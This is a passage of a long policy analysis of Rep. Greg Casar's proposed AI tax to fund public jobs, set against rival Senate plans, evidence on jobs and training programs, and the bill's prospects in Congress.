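The type of spending may matter more than the average cost per job. *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2011) estimated a cost of $170,000 per job when comparing states, and about $400,000 when following states over time. Education grants seemed to create no additional jobs, possibly because states used them to replace their own spending, as local governments sometimes did under CETA. Infrastructure spending and support for poor households had strong effects. The estimated cost was below $100,000 per job when the education money was excluded.

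Other grants to states appear to have created jobs for much less money. Chodorow-Reich and three colleagues found that each extra $100,000 in Medicaid grants produced 3.8 years of employment, or about $26,000 per year of employment, according to the blog The Incidental Economist. The grants probably did this well because they spared states from sharp budget cuts. *Creating jobs via the 2009 recovery act* disputes this estimate and attributes the apparent advantage of Medicaid grants to factors that the earlier research left out.

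All of these estimates probably make Casar's plan look more effective than it would be. The government borrowed to pay for the stimulus, whereas his tax would take money from AI companies or their customers. The Federal Reserve was also holding interest rates near zero in 2009. If the Work Protection Administration hired many people while unemployment was 4%, the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates to prevent inflation.

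### Finding private work afterwards

In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs around the world. They compared public jobs with training, job search help and subsidies to private employers. They mainly looked at whether participants were more likely to have a job afterward than similar people who had not taken part.

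On average, the programs had little effect in the first year after they ended, but the results improved over the next two years. Training produced some of the larger long-term gains. Public jobs did worst, with negligible or even negative effects at every point researchers measured after the program.

A public job can delay the search for other work, because someone who spends 35 hours a week repairing a park has less time to apply for jobs. It may also teach skills that private employers don't need, or make them suspect that the applicant couldn't find anything else. Governments sometimes reserve public jobs for people with the poorest prospects, but this shouldn't explain the whole result, because a good evaluation compares participants with people in a similar position.

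More encouragingly for Casar, the review found that programs generally worked better in recessions and that they helped the long-term unemployed more than other people.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A trial in Austria tested how having a public job affects people. In 2020, the public employment service in Lower Austria guaranteed a job to everyone in the town of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least a year. The town includes Marienthal, where researchers in the early 1930s found that residents became isolated and apathetic after the local textile factory closed.

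Participation was voluntary. People received several weeks of preparation, then took a subsidized job with an existing employer or one created for them, for example in carpentry or gardening. For *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023), Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner matched 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start a few months before the other. They surveyed both groups while the second was still waiting to start.

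People in the first group were much more likely to be working and had higher incomes. They also had more social contact and more structure in their days, and they felt more valued by others. Their physical health did not change.

Kasy and Lehner also compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted combination of similar towns. Long-term unemployment fell sharply, and total unemployment fell by almost as much. If the new jobs had simply pushed other residents out of work, total unemployment would have fallen much less.

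The rise in employment is unsurprising, since the program gave a job to everyone who wanted one. The effects on people's lives are more interesting, but the trial was small and took place during the pandemic. The second group also knew jobs were coming, which may have made them feel better and so made the program's benefits look smaller. A trial with 62 jobs also can't show how a national program would affect wages or private hiring.

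Austria's employment service expected to spend about €30,000 per participant each year, roughly what it thought a year of unemployment cost in benefits and lost taxes. An American program would save much less, because Austria can keep paying unemployed people for years, while most US states stop regular unemployment benefits after 26 weeks or less.

The Austrian results are compatible with the review by Card and his colleagues, which measures private employment after programs end. Suppose 100 people take public jobs for two years, and 20 of them would otherwise have been working during that time. A year after the public jobs end, 40 have private jobs, the same number as without the program. By the review's measure, the program would have no effect. A study like the one in Marienthal would show 80 more people in work during the program, with the income and social contact that a job provides.

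### A recession or a lasting loss of jobs

The Work Protection Administration would be much more like CETA than the New Deal WPA, because local governments and nonprofits would do the hiring. Unlike many of the 2009–10 programs, it apparently would not give grants to private companies.

The reported hiring rule requires only that workers be adults. That is even looser than the rule in the Public Employment Program, CETA's predecessor, which from 1971 let local governments hire anyone who had been out of work for a week, later two weeks. Cook and his coauthors write that the federal government "put the money on the stump and ran". Local governments hired quickly and chose people much like their existing employees. About three-quarters of those hired had at least finished high school. Favoring educated workers was a weakness in a program meant to help poor people, but it could be an advantage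 if AI replaces educated office workers.

Casar's preference for permanent jobs may make displacement worse. Cook and his coauthors thought local governments were reluctant to rely on CETA because they expected the money to stop. A city that trusted the Work Protection Administration to pay for its building inspectors every year would have less reason to keep paying for them itself.

The WPA shrank from more than 3 million workers in fiscal year 1939 to an average of 271,000 in fiscal year 1943, as private employers started hiring again during the Second World War. Whether workers later find private jobs is a sensible way to judge a program meant for a recession, and the evidence from Card and his colleagues is a serious warning.

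If AI permanently reduced the need for human workers, few participants would find private jobs, however good the program was. It would then make more sense to judge the public jobs by the value of the work and by how people's lives improved, as in Marienthal. Competition with private employers for workers would also be less of a problem, because fewer of them would be hiring. But if AI replaced people only in some occupations, while hospitals and builders still needed workers, training would probably help more than a permanent public job.

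A lasting program would also cost far more than a temporary one. At $90,000 a job each year, employing 1% of today's labor force would cost about $460 billion over a three-year slump and more than $3 trillion over 20 years.

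## Other plans for taxing AI and using the money

Several senators also proposed taxes on AI in 2026. Bernie Sanders wants half the shares of every large AI company, Mark Kelly wants three new taxes on technology companies, and Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren would tax the data centers where AI runs. Casar would put most of the money into public jobs, while the senators would spend more on cash payments, unemployment benefits, training or health care.

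| Plan | What it taxes | Who gets the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the larger tax | People hired with public job grants, with up to 20% for training | House bill, August |
| Sanders | Ownership of large AI companies | Everyone, through payments and public services | Senate bill, June |
| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | Unemployed people, people in paid service jobs and small businesses | Senate bill, September |
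| Wyden | Data centers | Unemployed people, including those who retrain | Draft texts, October |
| Warren | Energy that data centers use | Unemployed people, students and patients | Magazine article, May |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue | Displaced workers, through retraining and public jobs | Plan announced in February |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced his bill on June 18, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill's text, taxes any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the hardware in them, advanced robots or the largest AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it would cover many more companies, including chipmakers such as Nvidia. Under a rule that Leddy describes in *Sanders calls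 for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, a company like Google would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the public would get shares only in that business.

Companies would pay by creating new shares. One with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. The company would spend no cash, but its existing owners would lose half of their stake.

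Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would keep affecting new investment. If investors bought $2 billion of new shares to pay for a data center, the company would have to issue the same number of shares to the fund. The public would gain $1 billion at the private owners' expense. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, or to build less.

In his summary of the bill, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000. That is $350 billion shared among 340 million people, or about $1,030 each, but the source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments, so much of the money would probably have to come from dividends. To cover the full amount that way, the companies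 would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the fund would get only half of each dividend. Large technology companies commonly pay dividends of less than 1% of their value, and many AI companies pay none. At 1%, each person would get about $200 a year. The fund could pay more by selling shares, but it would then own less of the companies.

The shares would also give the public votes, which a seven-member commission would cast. Sanders told reporters that its members could stop decisions that might cause widespread job loss, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through. This veto is a much more direct way to slow automation than a 3% tax. But a company that could not sell software to replace call-center staff would probably be worth less,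 which would reduce payments to the public.

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objects that the government could not stay neutral when buying from, taxing and investigating companies it partly owned. According to Leddy, DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds on natural resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the writing, art, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people. This argument supports giving the public a share of the wealth, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds with a stake in AI, which is much less than agreeing to hand over half their shares.

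### Taxes on usage, revenue and data centers

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and AI companies' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into a trust fund, which his office also describes in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

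The advertising tax could matter most in the early years. Google and Meta together earn well over $400 billion a year from advertising worldwide, at least twice the rough estimate of $200 billion for all AI sales. Advertising is also a steadier source of money than AI, although its growth is a poor measure of how many people AI has replaced.

Kelly would start the fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the new taxes would repay over time. Casar's tax would take at least five years to raise that much at its starting rates and today's AI sales. A similar advance would let the Work Protection Administration start making grants before the tax raised any money.

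Sen. Brian Schatz's plan is the closest to Casar's. He wanted a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). "Progressive" presumably means companies with more revenue would pay a higher rate. "Non-deductible" means a company could not subtract the tax from its profits when calculating its corporate tax. A deductible tax of $100 costs a profitable company $79, because it saves $21 in corporate tax, while Schatz's would cost the full $100. He would spend the money on retraining and on helping state and local governments hire displaced workers. Schatz announced the plan in February but does not appear to have introduced it.

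Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would tax data centers instead. In his August white paper for the Senate Finance Committee (2026), he argued that the tax would be targeted and easy for the government to administer. The plan had no tax rate, as the Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space* noted. On October 23, he released a draft of the tax, which would also end the fast write-off and other tax breaks for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The Tax Foundation warns that denying data centers the write-off would complicate the tax code and could drive AI investment overseas.

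In May, Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, with bigger centers paying more, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*, which quotes her article in *TIME*. She does not appear to have turned the idea into a bill, but a House bill, the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, would charge data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Techstrong.it. At that rate, a data center that drew a gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. If the AI that ran there brought in $10 billion, Casar's 3% tax would come to $300 million. Virginia has begun collecting a similar tax, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

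An energy tax has two advantages over Casar's. It would not fall when competition made AI cheaper, and it would apply to model training, which his tax on sales misses. But it would also apply to data centers that store photographs or stream films, and it would miss AI that runs abroad for American customers.

### Cash for everyone

The best use of the money depends partly on how much there is. Casar's tax might raise $6 billion a year at its starting rates. These rough figures show what that would buy:

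| Use of $6 billion a year | Cost per person | People |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments to all Americans | $18 | 340 million |
| Equal payments to everyone now unemployed | $880 | 6.8 million |
| Training courses | $5,000 | 1.2 million |
| 26 weeks of benefits for someone who earned $60,000, under Wyden's formula | $22,500 | 267,000 |
| Public jobs for a year | $90,000 | 67,000 |

An $18 payment would be pointless, so universal cash payments need a much larger source of money, such as Sanders's fund. Even that fund would pay each person far less than a wage. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, and a fund that paid out 5% a year would have to be worth more than $80 trillion to cover it.

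Casar objects to a small basic income partly because he thinks people want to work, and also because he thinks it would help the country accept mass unemployment. In September, he said Silicon Valley was offering "a little bit of UBI" to make high unemployment more tolerable, according to Common Dreams. He said it would be a bad idea to move toward 10% or 20% unemployment so that a few people could get very rich.

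Universal payments can be justified on grounds other than unemployment. If AI companies built their products from everyone's work, as Sanders argues, a retired teacher is owed a share as much as a laid-off programmer. Cash also reaches people who would get nothing from a jobs program, such as a translator who still has work but earns less, or a parent at home with a disabled child, without requiring them to prove that AI caused their problem.

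Cash payments don't necessarily stop people from working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's annual payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. In a later American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, low-income people who got $1,000 a month for three years worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. But jobs were available during both studies, so they provide little evidence about how people would live on cash if there were no jobs to go back to, which is Casar's concern.

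Some Democrats would give cash only to people AI might displace. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, called his version an "AI dividend", according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). The left-wing Working Families Party proposed a jobs program instead, though its platform did not explain how the program would work. A dividend for displaced workers could pay each recipient much more than a universal one, but officials would have to decide whom AI had displaced.

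### Better unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance already pays people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Payments can begin within weeks and give people time to look for work that suits them, so a former claims adjuster does not have to become a home care aide to pay the rent.

The main weakness is that benefits in many states are low or end quickly. Florida, for example, has long paid no more than $275 a week. Wyden's benefits bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of a person's earnings, up to a maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Blake reported that Wyden had introduced the bill, though the Senate Finance Committee calls the text a draft. Kelly's bill has the same 75% rate and 26 weeks.

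In a state where the average wage is $1,500 a week, the maximum benefit would be at least $1,000 a week. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would get $865 a week. A software developer who had earned $133,080 a year would get the maximum, which at $1,000 a week would be only 39% of their old pay. The plan would therefore protect a call-center worker quite well, but a well-paid professional much less.

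Wyden would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people regular benefits don't cover, including gig workers. The allowance might help young graduates who are struggling to find a first job, although much would depend on the rules and the amount.

States pay for regular unemployment benefits with a payroll tax on employers, so larger benefits could make workers more expensive compared with AI, a side effect Casar should dislike. Congress could avoid this by using money from an AI or data-center tax to cover the extra cost.

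Benefits also end. Wyden would allow a full year of them in a deep slump, but after that, people whose occupation AI had permanently taken over would still need another job or source of income.

### Public jobs

Asad Ramzanali argued for public jobs in the statement that Rep. Greg Casar's office published, saying that "the most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment." Paying people wages instead of benefits also gets work done that other people need.

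A public job can add less to government spending than its salary suggests, because the government no longer pays the worker unemployment benefits. During a deep slump, a person who had earned $60,000 might collect $45,000 in benefits over a year under Wyden's bill. If a county instead hired that person as an aide for $65,000, the net cost would be $20,000. Elderly residents would get a year of care for that money, and the aide would get health insurance. This assumes that the person would otherwise have been unemployed all year. If they would have found private work after three months, the net cost would be much higher.

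The two programs could also work against each other. An aide who earns $18 an hour makes $720 a week, while the worker who lost a $60,000 job would get $865 a week in benefits. Few people would take the public job until their benefits were about to end. That may be a sensible order, because people would have time to find private work first and the Work Protection Administration could concentrate on those who had been unemployed longest.

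### Training, with or without a job at the end

Many recent bills on AI and work would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would set up a national board to support training. In the House, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill to give companies a tax credit for training their employees to use AI, according to Axios. His approach has the advantage of reaching people before they lose their jobs.

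Training is attractive because it can pay for itself. If a $5,000 course gets someone into a private job for ten years, the government spends the money once and collects taxes afterward, while a public job costs $90,000 every year. Evaluations of past programs also tend to favor training over public jobs.

Casar's objection to relying on training alone is strong in a deep slump but weak while unemployment is 4%. A better objection at that rate is that nobody knows which skills will stay valuable. In 2021, for example, a programming course would have seemed a safe choice.

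Several training plans also offer more than training, which gives their supporters an answer to Casar's point about relying on training alone. Wyden would pay "transition wages" to displaced workers while they study. Schatz would have given trainees a living stipend and health benefits. Kelly would fund paid service positions that lead to careers relying on "human judgment, trust, physical presence" and relationships with people.

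Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. In his, Sperling says service jobs could give some experience and judgment to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. Sperling and Weingarten also helped announce Casar's bill, so they evidently don't think Congress has to choose between it and Kelly's.

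The disagreement is mostly about proportions, since Casar supports training too. As PRIA describes his bill, the 20% limit on training spending would not change with unemployment, but it would make more sense if the limit did change. Congress could allow half the money to go to training while employers were hiring, and reduce the share as job openings disappeared.

### Collect now, decide later

Gabriel Weinberg proposes collecting a token tax now, for example at 10%, and holding the money in a "lockbox" outside the normal federal budget. The law would reserve the money for displaced workers, but Congress would decide later how to help them. Weinberg argues that nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest, or when. He expects many people to need support even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, because the new jobs may go to different people and arrive at a different time.

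At today's sales, a 10% tax might raise $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The five-year total would pay for 1.1 million public jobs for a year, or 26 weeks of benefits for about 4.4 million people at $22,500 each. Having that money saved would be better than entering a recession with an empty trust fund.

Congress could still change the law and spend the money on something else. A lockbox with no beneficiaries would have few defenders, whereas parents would complain if Congress closed a child-care center. The fund also might not hold the cash, because the Treasury normally borrows a trust fund's surplus and gives the fund bonds in return, as it has done with Social Security. The Treasury would then have to raise the cash when the crisis came. The fund would still have a legal right to the money, which would spare Congress a fight over a new tax.

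Waiting to decide how to spend the money also works better for some uses than for others. Congress could raise unemployment benefits fairly quickly because state offices already pay them. Public jobs take longer to set up, so a reasonable compromise would be to save most of the tax revenue while unemployment is low and spend a little on preparing the jobs programs.

### Which plans fit together

Wyden's benefits bill would fit well with Casar's, because the benefits could support people until the public jobs were ready. Congress could pass both taxes, since Wyden's would fall on data centers and Casar's on AI sales. It could also combine Casar's tax with Warren's energy tax. However, an AI company that runs its own data centers would pay both Wyden's and Casar's taxes, and might pass them on to its customers.

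Kelly's usage tax and Schatz's revenue tax compete much more directly with Casar's. Congress could charge all three, but they would apply to largely the same sales. Charging one tax and dividing the revenue would be simpler. Kelly's advertising tax would not overlap, and could pay for Casar's agency while AI sales were still small.

Sanders's plan would be harder to combine with the others. If a company absorbed $1 billion of Casar's tax, the public would bear half the loss because it would own half the company's shares. Congress could instead adopt Sanders's fund and spend its money on Casar's jobs. If the fund did produce $350 billion a year, it could pay for about 3.9 million jobs at $90,000 each, but nobody would get a $1,000 payment.

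## Support, opposition and the path through Congress

By late August, three other House Democrats had cosponsored Rep. Greg Casar's bill. No committee appears to have held a hearing on it, and it will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar can reintroduce it in a Congress that his party controls, but Democratic leaders have not made an AI tax a top priority, and President Donald Trump could veto it.

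### The unions and advocacy groups behind it

Casar's office named four supporting organizations: the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action. The AFT is a union with about 1.8 million members, mostly in education and health care, and AFSCME is a union with about 1.4 million, mostly in state and local government. The office published no statement from either union explaining its support, but much of the grant money would go to the kinds of schools, cities and states that employ their members.

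The AFT also works with companies that would owe the tax. In 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Casar's office named no construction union among the bill's supporters, although housing and infrastructure are two of the program's main purposes. The list may be incomplete, but construction unions might also hesitate to support a tax on AI companies while data centers employ so many electricians and pipefitters.

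Alex Jacquez is policy chief of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group whose advocacy arm is Groundwork Action. He praised Casar for trying to "define who should pay the cost" of AI's effects on jobs. Sean Vitka, who runs Demand Progress Action, a group that campaigns on technology and civil liberties, said serious proposals on AI were "far too hard to find in Congress". Neither commented on the tax rates or on the choice of grants over direct hiring.

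Asad Ramzanali's support is also general. He told Casar's office that companies profiting from displacement should help pay for new jobs, but his October paper lists 34 ways to tax AI without recommending one.

Gene Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, was the best-known economic policymaker at the launch. He and AFT president Randi Weingarten joined the sponsors on their press call. Sperling's help suggests that the idea appeals to some Democrats outside the party's left wing, but he later endorsed Sen. Mark Kelly's rival bill as well.

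### Three cosponsors

PRIA lists Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs and Ro Khanna as cosponsors. Three is a small number for Casar, who chairs the nearly 100-member Congressional Progressive Caucus. The timing didn't help, since he introduced the bill in August and members spent much of the fall campaigning.

Casar has found it easier to get signatures on letters about AI. On August 10 he led 31 members of Congress in demanding information from OpenAI about a security incident, and 23 in a similar letter to Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Press Releases*. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to Stan (2026) in *Action, not vacation*. But signing a letter doesn't commit a member to a tax, and a Democrat worried about AI systems hacking companies may have no view on public jobs.

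No senator appears to have introduced a matching bill. In the Senate, neither Kelly's AI tax bill nor Sen. Bernie Sanders's had a cosponsor in late September, according to Roll Call.

Casar promoted the tax in August as part of what Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) called a "media blitz" for several of his AI proposals. He hoped to work with Republicans on limiting government surveillance rather than on taxes. In September he and Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The summaries of his press releases from August 10 to October 15 cover that bill and the companies' security incidents, but not the tax.

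### Critics of AI taxes in general

Hardly anyone has criticized Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, by name. No Republican lawmaker or technology trade association appears to have commented on it publicly. They had little reason to, because a bill from the minority party had almost no chance of a vote. Sen. Mike Rounds warned in June that a tax would send AI development elsewhere, but that was more than a month before Casar introduced the bill.

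Free-market groups have focused on Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "the most hideous form of crony capitalism" in Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*. (The $1,000 is a yearly payment.) The magazine objected that the government would seize private property and that its representatives could vote against a company's financial interests. Casar's tax would not change who owns the companies, so neither objection applies to it. Groups such as the Cato Institute would presumably oppose his bill for the same reasons they oppose AI taxes generally.

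The Tax Policy Center is skeptical for a different reason. Its economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel think the debate moved on to "which tax?" before lawmakers decided what a tax should do, according to Zaretsky's *A Spending Punt, AI Taxes, And Audit Immunity*. It is fair to ask what Casar's tax is meant to do, because if AI companies absorb it, employers have no new reason to keep their workers.

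Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and frequent critic of AI companies, has been more open to the idea. When Roll Call asked him in June about the push to tax them, he said it was "not bad". He wanted working people to have a say in how employers adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns. He also said Congress should consider other ways to make the companies work "for the public good". His comments predated Casar's bill.

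Republicans have gone further on measuring AI job losses. Sens. Jim Banks of Indiana and Jon Husted of Ohio joined two Democrats in introducing the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. As Osmonbekov describes it, the bill would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational forecasts, and provide for a study of a rapid retraining program. Casar's $20 million a year for the Bureau has a similar purpose, so that part of his bill might attract Republican votes if he introduced it separately.

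### What the AI companies have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closest to supporting a tax like this one. In a January essay that Roll Call quoted, he wrote that the extreme inequality he expects from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He also warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

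Amodei's suggested 3% tax on model revenue matches Casar's starting rate on the revenue measure. Amodei said only that the government would have the money "redistributed in some way", so he has not endorsed public jobs. Osmonbekov's account of his idea does not mention raising the rate when unemployment rises. An AI company might accept a fixed 3% tax but oppose one that could climb to 6% or 9% in a recession.

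Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes or public ownership. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, because Casar and five other lawmakers with AI proposals didn't respond to her requests for comment either. OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though the two apparently didn't agree on its size.

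### The industry's election money

Leading the Future, the industry's main political group, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Common Dreams, citing AI Money Watch, reported that the group started 2026 with $70 million. It also works through super PACs in New York and Texas, and through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

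AI Money Watch is a project of Demand Progress, whose sister organization endorsed Casar's bill, so it has a side in this argument. But super PACs must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, and anyone can check the figures. By early August, Leading the Future had spent the most on these five candidates:

| Candidate | Party and state | Amount spent in support |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million |
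| Melissa Bean | Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million |
| Ben McAdams | Democrat, Utah | Over $1 million |
| Rep. Ritchie Torres | Democrat, New York | Over $1 million |
| James Kingston | Republican, Georgia | Over $960,000 |

Jackson lost his primary, while Bean and Kingston won theirs. Four of the five are Democrats, which could help the industry now that Democrats will run the House. The group's stated goal is light regulation, though, and it does not seem to have campaigned on AI taxes.

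AI companies also disagree about regulation. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

In an August interview with MS NOW, Casar urged Democrats to refuse the industry's support. He predicted that Leading the Future would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today", referring to the pro-Israel lobby whose spending has divided the party. He thought Democrats would gain more from voters' trust than they would lose in donations. The midterms were a poor test of this, because Democrats won almost everywhere and voters had many other reasons to be angry.

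### What pollsters have asked

Pollsters don't appear to have asked Americans about Casar's tax, or about any tax on AI companies to pay for public jobs. The closest question is from a June poll by Justice Research Group for Working Families Power, a progressive organization. The poll found that 85% of working-class voters supported large-scale retraining and apprenticeship programs for workers whose jobs AI changes. Common Dreams' account of the poll doesn't include the sample size or exact wording, or mention any question about who should pay. The result is also slightly awkward for Casar, whose bill would limit training to a fifth of the money.

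In the same poll, 73% worried that AI would lead to job losses, and 62% feared that it would affect them or people close to them. In August, Gallup found that only 27% worried that technology could make their own job obsolete in the near future, according to Roll Call. The two results are compatible because people who feel secure in their own jobs may still worry about their relatives' jobs.

Polls show broad support for regulating AI. In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited by Common Dreams, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that slowed the technology's development. That question is better than most because it mentions a drawback. A Reuters poll published in October 2026 found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough. But people who want safety rules may not want a tax,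 especially if they expect it to make their AI subscriptions more expensive. A useful poll on the tax would mention both the jobs it would fund and the possible price increases.

### In committee until January

The House sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee, which would consider the new agency, and to Ways and Means, which would consider the tax. According to GovInfo, the Speaker decides how long Ways and Means has to consider it. Republicans chair both committees until January, and a chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it, as happens to most bills. The bill is numbered H.R. 10044, which means House members had already introduced about 10,000 others in this Congress.

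When the Congress ends, every bill that has not become law expires. Casar would then have to reintroduce his bill under a new number, and the three cosponsors would have to sign on again. He could also change the text, for example by adding a maximum tax rate if the bill lacks one.

Casar's bill has one advantage over the Senate's plans, because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. If the Senate wanted to pass Kelly's taxes, it would normally have to attach them to a bill that the House had already passed. Casar is not on the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax bills and would therefore be very influential.

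### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats in November, with two races still uncalled on December 4, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. They will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

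Casar and his three cosponsors should all return to Congress, since they ran in heavily Democratic districts in the party's best House election since 1990. Casar ran in a neighboring Austin district after Texas redrew its map. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator and early supporter of a token tax, wanted to tax commercial uses of AI and spend the money on apprenticeships. She sought a U.S. Senate seat, but Abdul El-Sayed won it. His campaign called for an independent agency to regulate AI.

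The size of the House majority could work for or against Casar. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party have a lot of influence when majorities are narrow. With 260 seats, Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill, so a few moderates could not stop an AI tax. But the party's leaders have less need to bargain with any small group that demands one. The Progressive Caucus is large enough to block bills if it votes together, but its members would be unlikely to block a health care bill to get a tax that only four of them had sponsored.

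### Is an AI tax on the agenda?

House Democrats plan to start their majority with health care, the war with Iran and Trump's tariffs, according to *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026). Five working groups are preparing the next bills, which aim to lower costs in areas including housing, energy, groceries and caregiving. Rep. Ted Lieu of California said Democrats would take up AI and data centers at some point, and promised public hearings.

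The AI bills that Democrats described after the election don't include a tax. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, lists plans to protect consumers from data centers' electricity costs, require independent testing of advanced AI, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named electricity costs as a priority. Casar said that week that AI executives should testify under oath. Democratic committee chairs can arrange that testimony without Republican votes, and questioning executives about layoffs would give his tax a lot of publicity.

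Casar's best chance of winning support may be with the working groups on housing and caregiving, since his proposed agency would fund both. A member who wants cheaper child care might support his grants without caring much about AI, but could also fund child care with a different tax.

Democrats' main tax debate is over large tax cuts for working and middle-class people, not Casar's tax. *Dems Debate Tax Reforms as They Eye an Affordability Agenda* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes two competing plans. Sen. Chris Van Hollen's would raise taxes on high incomes enough to increase federal revenue by $264 billion over a decade. Sen. Cory Booker's would reduce it by up to $6.4 trillion, of which a higher top tax rate would recover about $1.4 trillion. If Casar's tax raised $6 billion a year, it would cover about 1% of the remaining $5 trillion over a decade, so Democrats who want to pay for tax cuts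 could raise much more from other sources.

### Sixty votes or fifty-one

A House majority could pass Casar's tax, but in the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, blocking a final vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Even if all 56 Democrats supported the bill, it would need four Republicans. Hawley might be one, but there is no obvious second. On December 1, Schumer kept his position as leader after a challenge from Van Hollen, who wants to abolish the filibuster. Schumer has not committed to keeping or abolishing it since the election, according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.

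Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending, would avoid the filibuster. A reconciliation bill needs only 51 votes when every senator takes part, so Democrats could pass one even if five of their own senators opposed it. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their other purposes.

The tax should qualify for reconciliation, and so should the grants if the bill provides the money directly. The conditions on the jobs are less certain to qualify. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that Democrats could not use reconciliation to raise the federal minimum wage to $15. Casar's requirements for health coverage and paid leave might survive because they apply only to employers that accept a grant. The rule that a human must perform the job's main duties would be harder to defend as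 a budget measure.

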